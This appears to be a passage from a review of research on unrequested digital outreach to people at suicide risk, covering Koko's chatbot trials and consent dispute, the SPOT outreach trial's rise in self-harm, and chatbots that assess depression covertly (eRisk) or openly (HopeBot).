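| Randomised at sign-up | 19,612 | 19,838 |
| Flagged | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up | 325 | 327 |
| Reported using a crisis service | 159 | 130 |
| Share of those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Share of everyone flagged | 20.5% | 16.1% |

The often-quoted 23% is the relative difference between 48.9% and 39.8%. The absolute difference is nine percentage points, or one extra person using a service for every 11 in the treatment group. The 95% confidence interval for the relative rise runs from 3% to 46%, so the true effect could be very small. Assuming that nobody who didn't answer the follow-up used a service, the difference shrinks to about four points, or one extra person for every 23.

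Drop-out is a serious problem because 59% of the flagged users never answered, and they were slightly more likely to be at high risk than those who did. Jaroszewski and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically and got almost the same result. But such estimates rely on information about the people who dropped out, and Koko hadn't recorded their age, gender or history of treatment. The benefit would vanish if, among those who didn't answer, people in the treatment group were about seven percentage points less likely to use services than the controls. This is possible because people who had just rejected the bot's advice may have been reluctant to report back to it.

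Self-report probably inflates the figure, because Koko could not check whether anyone had contacted a service. The treatment group had told the bot how likely they were to contact one, and most had then seen its answers to common objections. So they had more reason than the controls to say yes when the same bot asked whether they had followed through. The word "try" is also vague, and some people may have counted opening a link.

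Among people who had told the bot they weren't in a crisis, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service, about the same as the rate for the whole control group. This makes the self-reports look especially doubtful. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had been in a crisis after all, but it could equally mean that quite a few people reported using a service without having contacted one.

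Even if the rise is real, the replies to people's objections may not have caused it. People who explored more of the menu were no more likely to report using a service. Just asking people how likely they were to use one may have caused the rise.

The trial also didn't test whether sending an unrequested message is better than sending none, because the bot wrote to both groups. Nearly three quarters of those who answered the follow-up said the bot had done a good job of helping them, with no significant difference between the groups. The trial didn't record later self-harm, an outcome that proved important in a much larger trial of outreach to patients.

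### A one-minute exercise for people sent by other platforms

Koko ran its second trial in August and September 2022, this time with people aged 18 to 25 who came from other platforms. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), which Morris co-authored, reports the results. The system searched platforms including Discord, Telegram and Tumblr for more than a thousand keywords, from "depression" to "sewer-slide", a disguised spelling of "suicide". People who posted one were directed to Koko's chatbot. This was closer to cold contact than the first trial, because a Tumblr user might never have heard of Koko.

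Because a keyword search catches many harmless posts, the chatbot asked people what they were struggling with, and only those whose answers suggested a risk entered the trial. The control group received the number of a crisis hotline. The others received a "single-session intervention", a self-guided exercise completed in one sitting. It took about a minute and asked what had upset them, what might help them cope and whom they could talk to. It ended with details of a hotline and a safety plan that people were asked to save as a screenshot. The exercise was a prewritten online form, although Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) describes it as powered by AI.

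The trial had 374 participants. Those who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness after ten minutes than those who got only the hotline number. They were also more than twice as likely to say that they had used the resources provided. This second result is hard to interpret because the two groups got different resources. The exercise suggested coping strategies such as hugging an animal, so someone who had tried one might have answered yes without contacting a hotline.

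Ten minutes is also far too short to show whether people felt better the next day or were less likely to harm themselves. The participants had all reached Koko, accepted its terms and answered its questions, so the results leave out people who found the redirection alarming and closed the window. There is no comparison with people whom nobody contacted.

### The dispute over consent

Koko was already facing criticism when this trial attracted attention in March 2023. Two months earlier, according to Edwards in Ars Technica, Morris had announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, a large language model, to write mental health support for about 4,000 people without telling them first. The crisis trial didn't use a large language model, but it drew the same complaint that Koko was experimenting on people who hadn't knowingly agreed to it.

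Participants in the crisis trial had consented only by accepting a privacy policy and terms of service that allowed Koko to use their data for research. Few people read such documents even when they are well, and Koko was showing them to people who might be suicidal. Malwarebytes quotes Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, who called the experiment "completely, horribly unethical". Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that Koko had collected details such as age and sexual identity, which could identify people in supposedly anonymous data. He also asked whether any participants had later killed themselves.

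The coverage also dwelt on the exercise's tone. The exercise asked people to promise to check their notifications the next day and showed a cat to those who agreed. Those who refused also got a cat, with the message "We still love you". In an interview, *We have to reach young people where they are* (Kantor, 2025), Morris described Koko's exercises as short and "cute", and argued that an effective service is useless if nobody uses it. This may well be right for a teenager who distrusts anything clinical, but the same humour could make someone close to a suicide attempt feel that they aren't being taken seriously. The trial can't isolate the effect of tone, because the material given to the two groups also differed in content and length.

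Morris's main defence was that asking for separate consent would have driven many people away before they reached help. He also pointed out that ethics boards sometimes waive consent for good reasons, and that platforms usually do even less to find out what happens to users in crisis. He would not say whether he thought the participants had meaningfully consented.

His argument is reasonable as a case against a long consent form, especially as the alternative was only a hotline number, but it is much weaker as a case against having independent experts decide in advance whether to waive consent. Stony Brook University's ethics board had determined that the project was "not human subjects research". Jessica Schleider, a co-author who was then a psychologist there, explained that Koko's staff had designed the study and collected the data, while her team had only analysed de-identified results.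 For the 2019 trial, Harvard's board had likewise approved the analysis of existing anonymous data. In both cases the university's review, as described, covered the analysis but not the decision to experiment on people in a crisis.

Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a $40,000 grant from 2022, held jointly with Morris, for a "Randomized Trial of Online Suicide Prevention Resources". If this was the same trial, as the title and year suggest, the project is harder to treat as purely an internal evaluation by Koko. In their 2019 study, Jaroszewski and colleagues had already asked how much apps should tell users about such experiments, and whether research in health apps should offer more benefit relative to its risks because the users may be vulnerable.

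### Koko since the dispute

Koko has continued to contact people first. Morris told Kantor that when the administrator of a Discord server installs Koko, it can identify members who are struggling and send them a direct message, even at three in the morning. The administrator has agreed to this, but the member may not have. Morris also said that Koko was starting partnerships to reach struggling users of companion chatbots and large language models.

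Morris recalled a user who had posted a suicide note and later wrote that the bot's message had saved their life. That may be true, but people who felt worse after such a message are less likely to write in. Koko measures outcomes such as hopelessness before and after each exercise, and again four weeks later when it can. He acknowledged that longer follow-up usually requires a research partner, because Koko isn't designed to keep people coming back.

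He also said that Koko's exercise had outperformed the others on 10 of 12 measures in a trial of roughly 8,000 people. He was apparently referring to *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single session interventions for depression*, which notes that the average effects of such exercises are typically small and that the evidence for depression is mixed. The trial compared exercises and did not test unrequested contact, so even a clear advantage for Koko's exercise would not show that people benefit when a bot interrupts them to offer it.

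### RallyPoint: too few people to test

A Harvard team tried to repeat the barrier-reduction exchange on RallyPoint, a social network for US service members and veterans. *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* sets out the plan. An algorithm would flag posts that suggested suicidal thoughts or other distress. RallyPoint's staff would send the author a supportive message with details of crisis services, as they already did, usually within 24 hours. Half of the flagged users would also see an automated pop-up that asked what was stopping them from seeking help and replied to their concerns. A day later, the researchers would ask the flagged users which services they had contacted.

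In this trial, both groups got a message from a human, which was an advantage over Koko's second trial. But it enrolled only 29 people between November 2023 and March 2025, and Harvard University stopped it because recruitment was slow. By comparison, Koko had flagged 1,580 people in six weeks.

RallyPoint had about 80,000 active users, so the size of the network doesn't explain the shortage. Koko invites people to write about what is upsetting them, whereas service members have reasons to keep quiet. Zuromski, Gowel and Nock developed an algorithm for such a network from 8,449 labelled posts. They note that service members and veterans rarely tell leaders or clinicians about suicidal thoughts. Earlier research by the Harvard team found that soldiers who died by suicide had been more likely than others to worry that treatment would hurt their careers. A system that relies on posts about distress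 will miss most of the people who hide it.

A companion trial, Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)*, was designed to show the flags to other users, with advice on how to reply. The person who wrote the post would not see the flag, the arrangement people had objected to in Samaritans Radar. About 40,000 users were to be shown the flags and compared with another 40,000, but the trial had enrolled 942 people in total when it too was terminated.

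### Automated replies inside research surveys

A scripted tool based on Koko's exchange did much worse in a study of people who had reported suicidal thoughts directly. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, recruited 74 American adults who had thought about suicide in the past week and sent them six short phone surveys a day for two weeks. Anyone who rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10 received the tool, ResourceBot, at most once a day. Participants had given informed consent and knew that nobody was monitoring their answers live and that automated messages would point them to help, so ResourceBot was closer to a scheduled prompt than to Koko's unexpected message.

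Thirty-six people received ResourceBot a total of 221 times, and they opened and submitted it 87% of the time. That figure overstates their engagement, because in 56 of the 192 completed exchanges the person skipped the opening question, which asked whether they were having a hard time. In the follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. The most common explanations were that it wouldn't help (46%) and that they had handled things on their own (42%). ResourceBot had a reply to "I can handle it on my own", the objection that Koko had left out, but the reply apparently persuaded nobody.

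The study was small and had no control group, and participants had only an hour to act, compared with a typical 11 hours in Koko's. Still, about 40% of Koko's controls reported using a crisis service without extra persuasion, so a result of zero suggests that the two groups of people, or the two ways of asking, were very different. One likely reason is past experience with crisis lines, which a third of the participants had called before and rated, on average, 1.12 out of 5 for helpfulness. Koko's exchange was designed to correct misconceptions, so it has little to offer someone who has tried a hotline and found it useless.

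Repeated messages can also distort the answers that trigger them. Coppersmith and colleagues warn that people may play down their suicidal thoughts, or stop answering, if they expect an unwanted response from researchers. An automated message is less intrusive than a phone call, but someone who finds it annoying can still avoid it by choosing a lower number.

A trial due to finish in December 2026 is better designed to measure the effect of a message. *Micro-randomized Trial to Assess Brief, Just-in-time Interventions* is intended to follow 185 adults during a hospital stay for suicidal thoughts or behaviour and for four weeks afterwards. They answer up to four phone surveys a day, and after each one the software randomly sends either an automated response suited to their current thoughts or nothing. Follow-up questions arrive within a couple of hours. The researchers can therefore compare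 how people feel with and without a message, though only over those hours and only among people who agreed to take part.

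## The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial: an offer of help followed by more self-harm

The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial compared patients who got an unrequested offer of help with similar patients who were not contacted, and followed both groups for 18 months. The trial selected patients by their answers to a depression questionnaire, and their own health systems sent the messages. Clinicians, not a chatbot, wrote the messages and answered the replies. For one of the two programmes offered, patients who got the offer harmed themselves more often than patients who got no offer.

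### Who received an offer

The trial took place in four US health systems that insure and treat their members. These systems routinely give the PHQ-9 at mental health visits and at primary care visits for depression. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for software to search the records each week for adults who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days of the past two weeks and had used the health system's online messaging in the past year. Earlier research suggested that about 4% of such patients would attempt suicide within 18 months, so most of the people this flag identifies will not attempt suicide in that time, even though it is much narrower than a high PHQ-9 total.

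Between March 2015 and September 2018, the software randomly assigned 18,882 patients to three groups. One group continued with usual care, and the researchers never contacted them or told them about the trial. The researchers offered the other two groups extra help for up to a year, on top of any care they already had.

One offer was care management. A care manager regularly sent the patient questions based on the Columbia scale about suicidal thoughts and plans, and used the score to recommend how soon the patient should see someone. If the patient had a specific current plan, the care manager recommended a mental health appointment within two working days. The care manager also reported to the patient's usual clinicians.

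The other offer was training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people who are repeatedly suicidal. *Psychotherapies in opioid use disorder* says Linehan found the cognitive behavioural therapy of the 1980s too focused on change. DBT teaches people to accept painful feelings as well as change how they respond to them, usually in individual and group sessions. The trial offered only a website with videos and exercises on four skills, and messages from a skills coach encouraging patients to practise. Two of the skills were forms of mindfulness, which means observing thoughts or emotions without judging them. The others were paced breathing and "opposite action", which means doing the opposite of what a painful emotion urges.

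### What the messages said

The invitations came from the care managers and skills coaches, all mental health clinicians with master's degrees. The messages expressed concern, described the programme and explained that it was voluntary research. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention* (Whiteside, Richards and Simon, 2021) includes the invitation from a pilot of the skills programme, which contained the line "a little extra help can be just what someone needs" and ended with "Sending care".

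The pilot invitation did not mention suicidal thoughts. Patients learned that these were part of the reason for the message only if they clicked through to a consent video. Whiteside and colleagues suggest that some patients may have felt singled out because they had disclosed such thoughts at a recent appointment, and propose telling patients that the coach writes to many people.

The pilot could not have detected the harm that the full trial found. Of the 60 patients invited, 56 opened the message, 26 agreed to take part and none complained. But the pilot did not measure self-harm, and at the expected rate of about 4% a year, only two or three of the 60 would have attempted suicide in a year.

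In the full trial, patients who didn't answer got a reminder by message or phone, and up to two more rounds of invitations over the next eight weeks. Some people consulted on the design had worried that repeated messages would be intrusive, and others that the outreach wasn't vigorous enough for people at such risk, so the researchers compromised on a maximum of three rounds. Simon and Shortreed report patients' responses in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*.

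| | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Got no offer, for example because of advanced illness | 201 (3%) | 232 (4%) |
| Declined | 1,345 (22%) | 799 (13%) |
| Never responded | 2,757 (44%) | 2,780 (45%) |
| Took part at least once | 1,927 (31%) | 2,416 (39%) |
| Took part beyond three months | 1,612 (26%) | 767 (12%) |
| Took part beyond nine months | 1,049 (17%) | 117 (2%) |

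Even these figures are generous, because a single visit to the website or one message to the coach counted as taking part.

### The effect on self-harm

The researchers looked for self-harm in medical and death records instead of asking patients about it. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), the trial's main paper, reports that 540 of the 18,644 patients with any follow-up had a self-harm event, and 45 of these events were fatal. There were 162 events in the usual care group, 172 in the care management group and 206 in the skills group.

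These figures correspond to 3.1%, 3.3% and 3.9% of patients after allowing for those who left their health system early, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The trial paper's abstract gives 3.27% for usual care, but this appears to be the care management figure printed twice.

The main analysis used hazard ratios. The hazard is the rate at which patients who haven't yet had an event during the trial have their first one, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.29 means a rate 29% higher. The method uses the time each patient was under observation, even if they left before 18 months. The intervals in the table show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. They are 97.5% intervals instead of the usual 95% because testing two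 programmes makes it more likely that at least one will appear to have an effect by chance.

| Outcome over 18 months | Care management vs usual care | Skills training vs usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any self-harm, fatal or not | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Self-harm leading to death or hospitalisation | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
| Broader definition, including possible self-harm | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

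Offering skills training significantly increased self-harm on the main measure, although the lower end of the confidence interval was only just above 1. The rise was about 0.8 percentage points, or one more person harming themselves for every 120 or so assigned to the offer. The increases on the other two measures were not statistically significant.

Care management made no clear difference to the risk of self-harm. The health systems had indicated that they were unlikely to adopt outreach unless it cut that risk by a quarter (a hazard ratio of 0.75). The confidence interval for care management rules out a benefit that large.

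### Why patients who never replied count

The analysis compared everyone assigned to each group, including patients who declined or ignored every message. It therefore measured the effect of offering the programme, whether or not patients used it. This effect matters to a service because it has to decide whether to write before it knows who will reply, and an unrequested message can affect someone who reads it and doesn't reply.

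*Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) explains the approach, which is named after the statistician Marvin Zelen and randomises people before asking for their consent. Comparing the usual care group with only those patients who took part would be misleading, because nobody can tell which usual care patients would have accepted an offer. A trial limited to volunteers would also leave out anyone the outreach upset or offended, and these people might use less of the treatment they need.

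Ethics boards waived consent for the randomisation because they judged that the offers added no more than minimal risk. They had considered that a programme might make things worse, and accepted that patients were free to refuse it. This result makes it much harder to assume that an unrequested offer of help carries minimal risk.

One of the boards also ruled that safety checks during the trial could not use data on patients who had actively refused. Those patients had the lowest risk of self-harm, so leaving them out made both programmes look worse. In spring 2019 a check found a possible increase in self-harm. When the researchers added the missing patients, the increase fell below the warning threshold, and the monitoring board recommended continuing. Simon and Shortreed concluded that safety checks should include everyone randomised.

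### Why self-harm might have risen

The increase in self-harm could be due to chance, but this is unlikely. If neither offer had any effect, about 3% of such trials would still show a difference as large as the one for skills training in at least one of the two comparisons. In an editorial quoted in Gratzer's *From the Editor*, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University argue that the trial was probably too small, because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that the trial could detect a modest benefit, but it doesn't explain a significant increase. Small trials that reach significance do tend to exaggerate the effect, though, so the true increase may well be less than 29%.

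Another possibility is that the skills programme improved the recording of self-harm. Patients in touch with a coach might have been readier to go to hospital after hurting themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The researchers planned two analyses to test this. One counted only severe self-harm, after which people have less choice about going to hospital. Its hazard ratio was 1.34, much the same as the main result. The other also counted possible self-harm that the medical notes didn't confirm, which should reduce the effect of patients being more open about their intentions. Its hazard ratio was lower, at 1.17, so better recording may account for part of the rise. But care management involved repeated questions about suicide and reports to the patient's clinicians, so if better recording were the main cause, we would expect a clear rise there too.

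The researchers, quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, suggest that such limited help may have disappointed some patients and left them more discouraged than before. This fits the finding that, in both programmes, patients who started and then stopped within three months had the highest risk of self-harm. There were 1,649 of these patients in the skills group and only 315 in the care management group. However, people may also stop using a website because they are getting worse, so the finding can't show that disappointment came first.

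The help may also have been too weak for these patients. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis, finds that full DBT reduces self-harm in young people, though *Pragmatic randomised controlled trial of two brief community practice-based interventions for self-harm* describes the wider evidence on DBT and similar therapies as inconsistent and of low certainty. A few videos provide only a small part of full DBT. Weak help would explain why patients didn't benefit, but to cause harm it would have to replace something better or leave people feeling worse. The Mental Elf reports that the three groups used other mental health services about equally, which is evidence against the videos having replaced better care.

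If the rise in self-harm is real, discouragement is therefore the most plausible explanation. In the pilot, one participant wrote that once their anxiety passed a certain point, they could do little to stop the terror from building. Someone who tries a breathing exercise in that state and finds it useless could conclude that nothing will help. Nobody asked the patients who dropped out of the full trial whether this had happened to them.

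Stanley and Dixon suggest that the delivery of the programmes may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them (*Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds*, Psychiatric News Alert, 2022). Some other digital versions of DBT have had better results. Users of an app called CALMA had fewer suicidal thoughts after using it than before (cited in *User-Reported Mechanisms of Change on a Suicide Prevention Website*), but before-and-after comparisons like this one and the one for the Weibo messages are weak evidence. Simon and Shortreed ask whether they "skipped a step" by going from trials with a few hundred motivated volunteers straight to many thousands of people who hadn't asked for help.

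The data don't firmly show that the messages were harmless and the skills training was the problem, even though both groups got similar invitations and only the skills group had a significant rise in self-harm. Dividing one hazard ratio by the other suggests that self-harm was about 21% more common with the skills offer than with care management. With 206 and 172 events, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from roughly 0.98 to 1.48, so the two offers may not have differed in their effect on self-harm.

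### Whether asking about suicide causes harm

Research gives little support for the common worry that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. None of the 13 studies in a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them.

The outreach trial provides some evidence on the effect of asking about suicidal thoughts repeatedly, but not of asking for the first time, because every patient had already answered a question about them on the PHQ-9. In the group offered care management, care managers could keep asking for up to a year, and the hazard ratio for severe self-harm was 1.03. This is mildly reassuring, but fewer than a third of the patients took part and the confidence interval extends to 1.51.

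The effect of asking a question can also depend on what the service does with the answer. Whiteside and colleagues cite interviews in which patients worried about how clinicians would use their response to the last PHQ-9 item. Some people fear losing their autonomy or being sent to a psychiatric hospital. Even a kind message, if it arrives unexpectedly a week or two later, could confirm that someone is acting on the answer.

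### Messages that ask for nothing

The trial's messages were based on an older method with a better record, "caring messages", which are short, unrequested notes in which a clinician expresses concern and asks nothing of the person. The best-known trial of the method, by Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom, involved 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or suicidal thoughts and had then refused further treatment. Half of them got letters at least four times a year for five years, and fewer of them than of the others died by suicide in the first two years. Berrouiguet, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention*, note that letters and postcards after a suicide attempt can reduce the risk of another.

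Text messages have had more mixed results. In 2019, Comtois and colleagues reported a trial with 658 US soldiers and Marines who had suicidal thoughts. Caring texts sent over a year made no significant difference to the main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to hospitalisation or medical evacuation. But among participants with follow-up data, 9% of those who got the texts had attempted suicide, compared with 15% of those who didn't. This difference is promising, but suicide attempts were a secondary outcome, and everyone in the trial had agreed to take part.

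Unlike caring messages, the outreach messages not only expressed care but also invited patients to enrol, practise skills and return to the website, and coaches sent reminders to those who were "overdue" for a visit. Before the results, Whiteside and colleagues had pointed out that caring messages are meant to make no such requests, and that nobody knew whether the combination would work. The requests may have mattered, because a reminder about unfinished exercises may feel like another failure to someone who is barely coping. This is only a hypothesis, since no trial has directly compared the two kinds of message in patients like these.

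### What applies to a chatbot

The trial gives a strong reason not to judge a chatbot by how many people use it. More patients took up the skills training than care management, and fewer declined it, but only the skills group had significantly more self-harm. Reply rates and short-term reports, such as the rise in crisis-line use that Koko's users reported within hours, can't rule out harm over the following year.

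A chatbot may be able to notice some problems sooner by asking after every exchange whether it is helping, and it can stop if it isn't. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory quotes Gregory Simon, who led the trial, as saying that a team can't know how a patient is receiving a message without real-time feedback, and shouldn't keep contacting someone who finds the messages unhelpful. But asking only works with people who answer, and about 45% of the patients in each group never responded to an invitation.

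Other findings are harder to transfer to chatbots. The messages came from clinicians in a health system the patients already used, and SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) notes that all of them had access to specialist mental health care. A person who has no other care might gain more from a chatbot, or might have nowhere else to turn if it disappoints them. The trial also can't show how people would respond to replies from a large language model. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar warn that results from this kind of trial may not apply even to a different form of invitation. The exact figure of 29% therefore shouldn't be applied to any chatbot.

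Detecting a similar effect among ordinary users would take a much larger trial, because self-harm is much rarer among adults in general. Together, the usual care and skills groups had 368 self-harm events among about 12,400 people with frequent suicidal thoughts.

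## Chatbots that assess depression in conversation, openly or covertly

Every patient in the outreach trial had already answered a question about suicidal thoughts. A service that flags people from their posts or phone data doesn't have that answer, so its chatbot may have to check in conversation whether the flag is correct. The chatbot can tell people that it is assessing them for depression or hide the assessment in small talk.

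In the eRisk research competitions, chatbots covertly assess simulated people for depression. HopeBot, a chatbot from University College London, openly gives volunteers the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Neither project sends unrequested messages to real people or starts with people already flagged as at risk.

### How a covert interview works

eRisk is an annual competition in detecting mental health risks from what people write. It began in 2017, and according to Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, the organisers added a conversational task in 2025. Entrants build software that talks with "personas", which are large language models playing people with different degrees of depression. The software must estimate each persona's score on the Beck Depression Inventory without asking about depression.

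The inventory is a 21-item questionnaire, with each item scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 63. It overlaps with the PHQ-9 on sadness, sleep, appetite and suicidal thoughts, but also covers crying, irritability and loss of interest in sex. In the 2026 competition, scores up to 13 counted as minimal depression, 14 to 19 as mild, 20 to 28 as moderate and 29 or more as severe.

*DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes an entry that came second among 21 teams. The system divides the work between two language models and ordinary code. One model, the interviewer, opens with a casual greeting and asks about mood and recent pleasures, for instance "How have you been feeling in general lately?" Its instructions are to be warm, to ask one question at a time and never to mention depression, mental health or diagnoses.

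After each reply, the second model reads the whole conversation and scores all 21 symptoms. It also gives its confidence in each score and quotes the words it relied on. A symptom gets 1 point if the persona says it happens "sometimes" and 3 if the persona says it happens "all the time".

The code then chooses the next topic, favouring symptoms that seem severe or whose scores are uncertain. For example, if a persona has complained of tiredness and sleep is still unscored, the code picks sleep, and the interviewer links its question to the tiredness. The interviewer can use 12 prepared opening questions and 17 follow-ups. The conversation ends after at most 18 turns, or earlier if the scores have settled or enough symptoms have come up. The interviewer thanks the persona warmly and says goodbye without mentioning the score.

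There is no prepared question about suicidal thoughts. The scorer can give that item more than zero only if the persona raises the subject, so someone planning suicide who didn't mention it would score the same as someone who had never considered it. This is a serious flaw in a tool meant to check on people at risk, and it is hard to fix while the assessment stays covert, because asking about wanting to die would reveal its purpose.

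### How accurate the entries were

The competition's main measure subtracts the gap between the estimated and true scores from 63, then divides the result by 63. Gong and Guecha's best run averaged 0.9063. This means its estimates were off by an average of 5.9 points, not that 91% of them were correct. An error of that size is enough to classify minimal depression as mild, or mild as moderate.

The table shows the results of several entries, converted into points. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 winner. For comparison, the last row shows the result of guessing 18 for every 2025 persona and picking four symptoms at random, without any conversation.

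| Entry | Average error in points | Right severity band | Key symptoms identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, best entry | 4.7 | 55% | 30% |
| 2026, Gong and Guecha | 5.9 | 55% | 19% |
| 2025, Marmol-Romero and colleagues, best run | 4.4 | 58% | 29% |
| 2025, same team, questions only | 7.6 | 41% | 21% |
| 2025, guessing | 10.7 | 25% | 19% |

The conversations clearly provided some information about severity. But guessing would have scored 0.83 on the main measure, better than five of the 13 runs on the 2025 scoreboard, which Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *DS@GT at eRisk 2025*. Gong and Guecha's best run was no better than chance at naming a persona's four main symptoms. (The severity bands changed between the two years, so only the other columns are roughly comparable.)

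For someone who isn't depressed, the direction of a system's error matters more than its average size. One 2026 persona had a true score of 6, in the minimal range, but Gong and Guecha's system scored it 28 with one interviewer model and 20 with another, both in the moderate range. The system also overestimated the scores of four other personas. Gong and Guecha attribute this to the difficulty of getting candid answers from evasive personas. Evasiveness is an odd explanation for scores that were too high, unless the scorer took it as a sign of depression. A service that used such a system to check the people it had flagged could wrongly confirm depression in a healthy person who was merely reluctant to chat.

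The choice of model can also change the result. Miyaguchi and colleagues gave the same instructions to several models in 2025. GPT-4o's estimates averaged about 11 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 28, while the personas' true average was 20. Each model's ratings of its own confidence averaged at least 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models correctly added up their own 21 item scores only 23% to 61% of the time.

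Even these figures probably overstate what a product could do with one conversation. Gong and Guecha's system interviewed each persona 20 times, which a real person would be unlikely to tolerate, then worked out a consensus and submitted the interviews whose totals came closest to it.

### What simulated people cannot show

A persona's "true" score is a number its designers chose. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the 12 personas for 2025. Three clinical psychologists helped design a profile template with a life story, a style of speaking, up to four main symptoms and a score. A language model then wrote sample conversations for each persona, and another model estimated the score from them. If the estimate differed from the chosen score by five or more points, the team generated new conversations.

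This check makes sense for building a consistent character, but it also selects personas whose depression a language model can detect. Real people are not selected this way, and they include some who talk about football when they are desperate and some who complain constantly but are fine.

Two other psychologists talked to the personas and gave them an average of 3.9 out of 5 for realism and related qualities. They rated the severely depressed personas lower for engagement, which fits how severe depression often looks. But even a disengaged persona answers every message. It can't feel hurt on learning what the chat was for, and it faces no consequences for what it reveals.

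Personas can also contradict themselves. When asked whether it had been harder on itself than usual, one 2026 persona said no in one session and "definitely" in another. The answers differed because a language model picks its words partly at random, whereas a person's answer might change with their mood.

The mix of personas is also unrealistic. Nine of the 12 in 2025 had at least mild depression, a far higher share than among users of a large platform, so overestimating depression does less damage in the competition than it would in real use.

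### HopeBot asks openly

HopeBot runs on GPT-4o and accepts typed or spoken answers in English or Mandarin. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a session with up to 20 turns of general conversation, then the nine PHQ-9 questions in order, then feedback. The user knows the questions are a depression questionnaire and sees the score at the end.

HopeBot's language model matches each answer to one of the PHQ-9's four response options. If someone says "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot asks which option fits best instead of guessing. Ordinary code then adds up the points, which avoids the arithmetic mistakes that Miyaguchi and colleagues found. HopeBot bases its explanations on searches of a collection that includes therapy transcripts, a therapists' guide and helpline directories.

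In March and early April 2025, the team tested HopeBot on adults who had answered advertisements in the UK and China. Each participant filled in the PHQ-9 alone and then again with HopeBot in the same session. The analysis covered 132 people, 68 from the UK and 64 from China.

HopeBot and the form gave identical scores for 59 people (45%), and the median difference was one point. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.92. HopeBot's scores were not consistently higher or lower than the form's. Still, HopeBot put 37 people (28%) in a severity band next to the one the form gave them, which could matter a great deal if clinicians use the band to decide whom to call.

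This agreement is probably inflated, because everyone completed the form first and could remember their answers and repeat them to HopeBot. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend varying the order or leaving time between the two. Also, no clinician interviewed the participants, so when the scores differed, nobody could tell which was more accurate.

HopeBot's agreement with the PHQ-9 form also limits what it can add to a flag. If the flag came from the PHQ-9, asking the same nine questions again will mostly reproduce the result, including any mistakes. HopeBot could add more if the flag came from software that analyses posts. By the earlier calculation, about 15% of the people such software flags in the general population would be depressed. If everyone flagged then answered the PHQ-9, and its mistakes were unrelated to the software's, about half of those scoring 10 or more would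 be depressed. This improvement depends on people replying.

### Preference, trust and safety

Of the 132 participants, 92 (70%) preferred HopeBot to filling in the form alone, and 115 (87%) said they would use or recommend it. Forty-four (33%) asked it to explain a question or the scoring, and 41 of them found the explanation helpful. This is a good reason to use conversation rather than a form alone, since misunderstanding a question can lead to a wrong flag.

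Guo and colleagues report that 71% had greater confidence in HopeBot's score than in the form's, but that is 53 of only 75 people who compared the two. Most of the other participants had received identical scores. Those who trusted HopeBot over the form often mentioned its guidance and examples. Some who preferred the form thought the chatbot's prompts had made them overthink. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong score more convincing, so trust is weak evidence of accuracy.

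The participants were also a favourable audience. They had volunteered, 64% regularly used large language models, and about 70% had minimal or mild symptoms. The team excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled, mostly for leaving much of the survey unfinished or giving very short, copied or incoherent answers. This is reasonable quality control, but it may have removed people who found the study tedious. Participants who had used mental health services were less willing to recommend HopeBot and found its advice less helpful.

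A full session also took about 25 minutes, compared with two or three for the paper form. Study volunteers may accept that, but a person interrupted by an unexpected message probably won't.

*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the chatbot's safety features in more detail. HopeBot presents itself as a supportive screening tool, not a diagnostic or emergency service. When someone uses certain words about self-harm or acute distress, it interrupts the session, sends a prewritten supportive message and lists crisis services. These include Samaritans and the text service Shout in the UK, and major psychiatric hospitals in China.

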